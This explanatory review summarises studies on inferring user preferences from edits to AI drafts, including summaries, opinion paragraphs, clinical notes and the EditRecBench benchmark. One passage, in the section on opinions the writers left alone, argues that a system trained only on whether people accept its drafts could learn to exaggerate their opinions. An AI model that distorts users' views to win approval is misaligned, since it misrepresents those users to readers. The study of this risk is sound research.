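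People often only cut parts of a summary, while GPT-4o rewrote it. Some of the difference in word variety probably comes from length, because longer texts repeat more words. For managers, people's and GPT-4o's revisions were much more alike.

The improvement from the list of preferences (p = .003) is based on eight people, who all seem to have just removed sentences. This method also made participants wait longer for each summary, which may have driven away the more careful ones. Gröner and Chiou therefore don't trust the improvement and conclude that neither learning method helped people.

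They think simulated users are easier to learn from because their styles are more extreme and consistent than real people's. The simulation also used GPT-4o for everything, and the model may interpret its own revisions more easily than a person's.

One participant had to make a summary of NotebookLM, a Google research tool, exciting and fun for children. They shortened it, cutting the release dates and the types of customer. From this one revision, GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery, which would make television for children dull. The draft already had both features, and the participant had only left them unchanged. The prompt encouraged this mistake by instructing the model to use the changes the user had made "(or not made)".

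Even correct inferences did not always help. When GPT-4o noted that a user had shortened a summary, it did not record the original or edited length, and later summaries were no shorter.

The participants also rated how well each draft suited its audience, from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated with edit distance at only −0.32, so they explain about a tenth of the variation in how much a person changed from one summary to the next. A system that minimizes edit distance, as CIPHER is designed to, therefore optimizes a measure only loosely related to how suitable people find its drafts.

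The study is small, with only 13 people revising for children, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers chose the audiences and did not ask participants to explain individual changes. The results show that people and GPT-4o edit differently for the same purpose, but they do not show what people edit for when they choose the purpose themselves.

### Would a better model make a better user?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, simulated users built on more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users on coding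 and writing tasks, for all 24 simulators tested.

Better instructions may not be enough either. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the simulator to be terse and showing it real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had to change the model's weights to close the gap.

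Researchers can simulate a less diligent user by having it overlook some preferences at random, as Misra and colleagues' weak user does. But real people don't overlook things at random. If they mostly cut, their edits will give plenty of evidence that they dislike long drafts and very little about what they would have liked to add.

### Opinions that the writers left alone

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied texts that should matter more to the people editing them. They asked 1,501 UK adults about three political proposals each, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. The researchers then told the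 writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually only slightly. The median similarity between an edited paragraph and its draft was 0.96, where 1 means identical. The researchers had planned to analyze edit distance, but edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that they instead analyzed whether writers made any edit at all.

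The edit rate stayed below 30% even when the model had seen only the rating and had to make up every reason in the paragraph. Most writers accepted these made-up reasons without changing a word, although they had just listed their own.

Participants preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%, with no preference in the rest. Just over half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better.

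More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. They judged the same writers differently depending on which version they read, even though the AI versions included the writers' edits. Writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme (4.5) and more optimistic (9.6) in the AI versions, but less angry (−3.7). Readers of these versions were also likely to think the writers better educated and richer. AI made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with the writers' descriptions of themselves.

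Writers welcomed some of these effects, such as seeming clearer, but most did not want to seem more extreme. To test whether writers were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning before they edited, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

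The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. A narrower form of ignorance remains possible, because a general warning does not show a writer which sentence goes too far, and the writers never saw how readers had judged them.

In another test, the researchers generated several AI paragraphs and chose the one whose strength of opinion was predicted to be closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI version, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. A system that learned only from whether people accept its drafts could therefore learn to exaggerate their opinions.

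### What an unedited draft can mean

The two studies treat unedited text in nearly opposite ways. Gröner and Chiou removed people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. They acknowledge that an unchanged summary could mean either a good draft or little effort, and their conclusions stayed the same when they put these people back in. Röttger and colleagues took the low edit rate, along with writers' preferences, as evidence that people endorse AI text.

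Approval explains many of the unedited opinion paragraphs, but not all. Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited and preferred 63% to their own version, so at least 14% went unedited even though the writer did not prefer them. Indifference may also explain some of the unedited paragraphs, but it is probably not the main reason, since writers gave the issues a median importance of 65 out of 100.

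Eighteen people finished Gröner and Chiou's study in under five minutes. They can't have read all ten summaries in that time, so they probably lacked time or made little effort. If one of them left a phrase unchanged, this shows nothing about whether they liked it.

People may also accept a draft's framing because they never think of another. Writers who received reasons they hadn't given may have found them convincing, or at least good enough. Similarly, the manager might have started the heating email with warmer flats if they had written it from scratch. Because the draft started with energy costs, they kept that focus and corrected the wording.

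It is even harder to learn from what a draft leaves out. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft medical notes from speech, points out that reviewers can correct an error they see but must notice for themselves that something is missing. Suppose the draft doesn't mention that the heating will be off on Tuesday. If the manager sends the email unchanged, the system shouldn't infer that they wanted to keep this from the tenants.

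How much text people leave alone also depends on who they are. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers. They made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, but researchers with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more. An unchanged sentence may therefore be better evidence of approval when it comes from an experienced editor.

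Leaving text unedited can still be a sign that it is good. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), people revised spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers, and they changed less when the drafts were better. The log also included changes that users may not have intended. Whenever someone changed the text, the software set the video to pause during the description, and users didn't always switch this off. A system trained on the log could end up treating these pauses as a preference.

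### When the writer is responsible for the text

Clinicians edit AI drafts as part of their work and are responsible for the final text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports editing figures for 960 notes from clinic visits. Physicians left only 14.9% of the notes unedited, but the median change was 9% of the words. Each physician's average ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a small edit may be normal for one physician and a sign of an unusually good draft for another.

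Clinicians are also selective about AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study of 919 replies, clinicians started from a blank page 42% of the time. Only about a quarter of all replies sent contained more than a tenth of the draft's text.

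In one example, the draft for a patient recovering from norovirus advised waiting up to three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician noted which test the patient was about to have, changed the wait to four weeks and added some sympathy. A system that looked only for style would learn about the sympathy and miss the changes to the medical advice.

Simulated users in CIPHER's tests changed style and left the facts alone, but physicians sometimes keep a draft's pleasantries and change its substance. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, with examples of such edits.

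People sometimes add far more than they cut. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. (The paper's total for the final notes is about 6,000 words lower than these figures imply, but correcting for that gap would still leave far more additions than deletions.) Unlike people who summarize a Wikipedia article for a study, these doctors knew things about their patients that the drafts didn't contain.

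*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* gives the most detailed account of what clinicians change. Eight annotators labelled 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 7% had a change of style.

The last figure understates edits to style in the everyday sense. The list had only two style labels, certainty and politeness, and none for shortening or reorganizing a text, though the researchers often saw clinicians do both. The list also counts changing "due to" to "likely due to" as style. By that rule, the manager's "up to" would count as style even if it corrected a mistake. Agreement between annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.57), and the researchers say they can't determine why clinicians made any of the edits.

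Guo and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 clinicians they interviewed edited notes for billing, legal protection or consistency with the evidence. A neurosurgeon, for example, made sure a note gave the number of weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving an operation. CIPHER might infer a preference for detail from that edit, since neither version of the note mentions the insurer's rule.

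Some clinicians now give the system more information before it writes, for example by saying aloud where a rash is when the patient points to it. These interviews are better evidence of clinicians' reasons than the edits are, but most participants were frequent users who had volunteered. They also discussed their general habits and examples from earlier studies, so their explanations don't establish why anyone made a particular edit in the collection.

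People who use chatbots may do much of their editing before the final draft. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), a quarter of 36 submitted texts had major rewrites and 58% had few or no edits, but the writers had already exchanged up to 18 messages with the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot's last draft with the submitted text leaves out every change they asked for in those messages.

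### Requests based on what only the user knows

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether models can predict these requests. Its benchmark, EditRecBench, uses real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. A model reads a conversation up to a draft and suggests five things the user might ask for next. Another model counts this as a success if at least one suggestion covers every change in the user's actual request.

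On 1,136 test conversations, the eight models succeeded between 10% and 47% of the time. Offering everyone the same five popular requests, such as making the text shorter, succeeded 17% of the time.

The best model predicted only 18% of requests that contained new information, compared with 57% of those that didn't. In one conversation, a user who wanted an email about a training session asked the model to add that the session could be held during the team's Monday meeting, which hadn't been mentioned before. Kikuta doesn't report how many requests contained new information, but the scores imply that about a quarter did.

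Some of the successes in this group were probably lucky guesses, since the five popular requests alone covered 9% of it. A model could also guess that the manager would add "up to" to the heating email, because people often qualify figures. It still wouldn't have the information that the installer had called 40% a maximum.

The share for direct edits could be higher or lower than a quarter. Kikuta excluded conversations that contained redacted personal information, which may have removed many requests based on private facts. Users may also type a missing name or date themselves instead of asking for it. In the study of video descriptions, 88% of the insertions into the weaker drafts added missing information. But the editors could usually have found it in the video, so information missing from a draft isn't always private.

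Kikuta also trained a model to decide when to show the suggestions. At one setting, it hid 72% of them and raised the best predictor's success rate from 47% to 62% on those it showed. The model was much worse at judging whether a prediction would succeed when it was given the conversation without the suggestions, scoring about 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

The benchmark tests whether a model can predict what change a user will make, not why. A model that correctly predicts "make it shorter" gets full marks whether the user likes short texts or is filling in a form with a 500-character limit.
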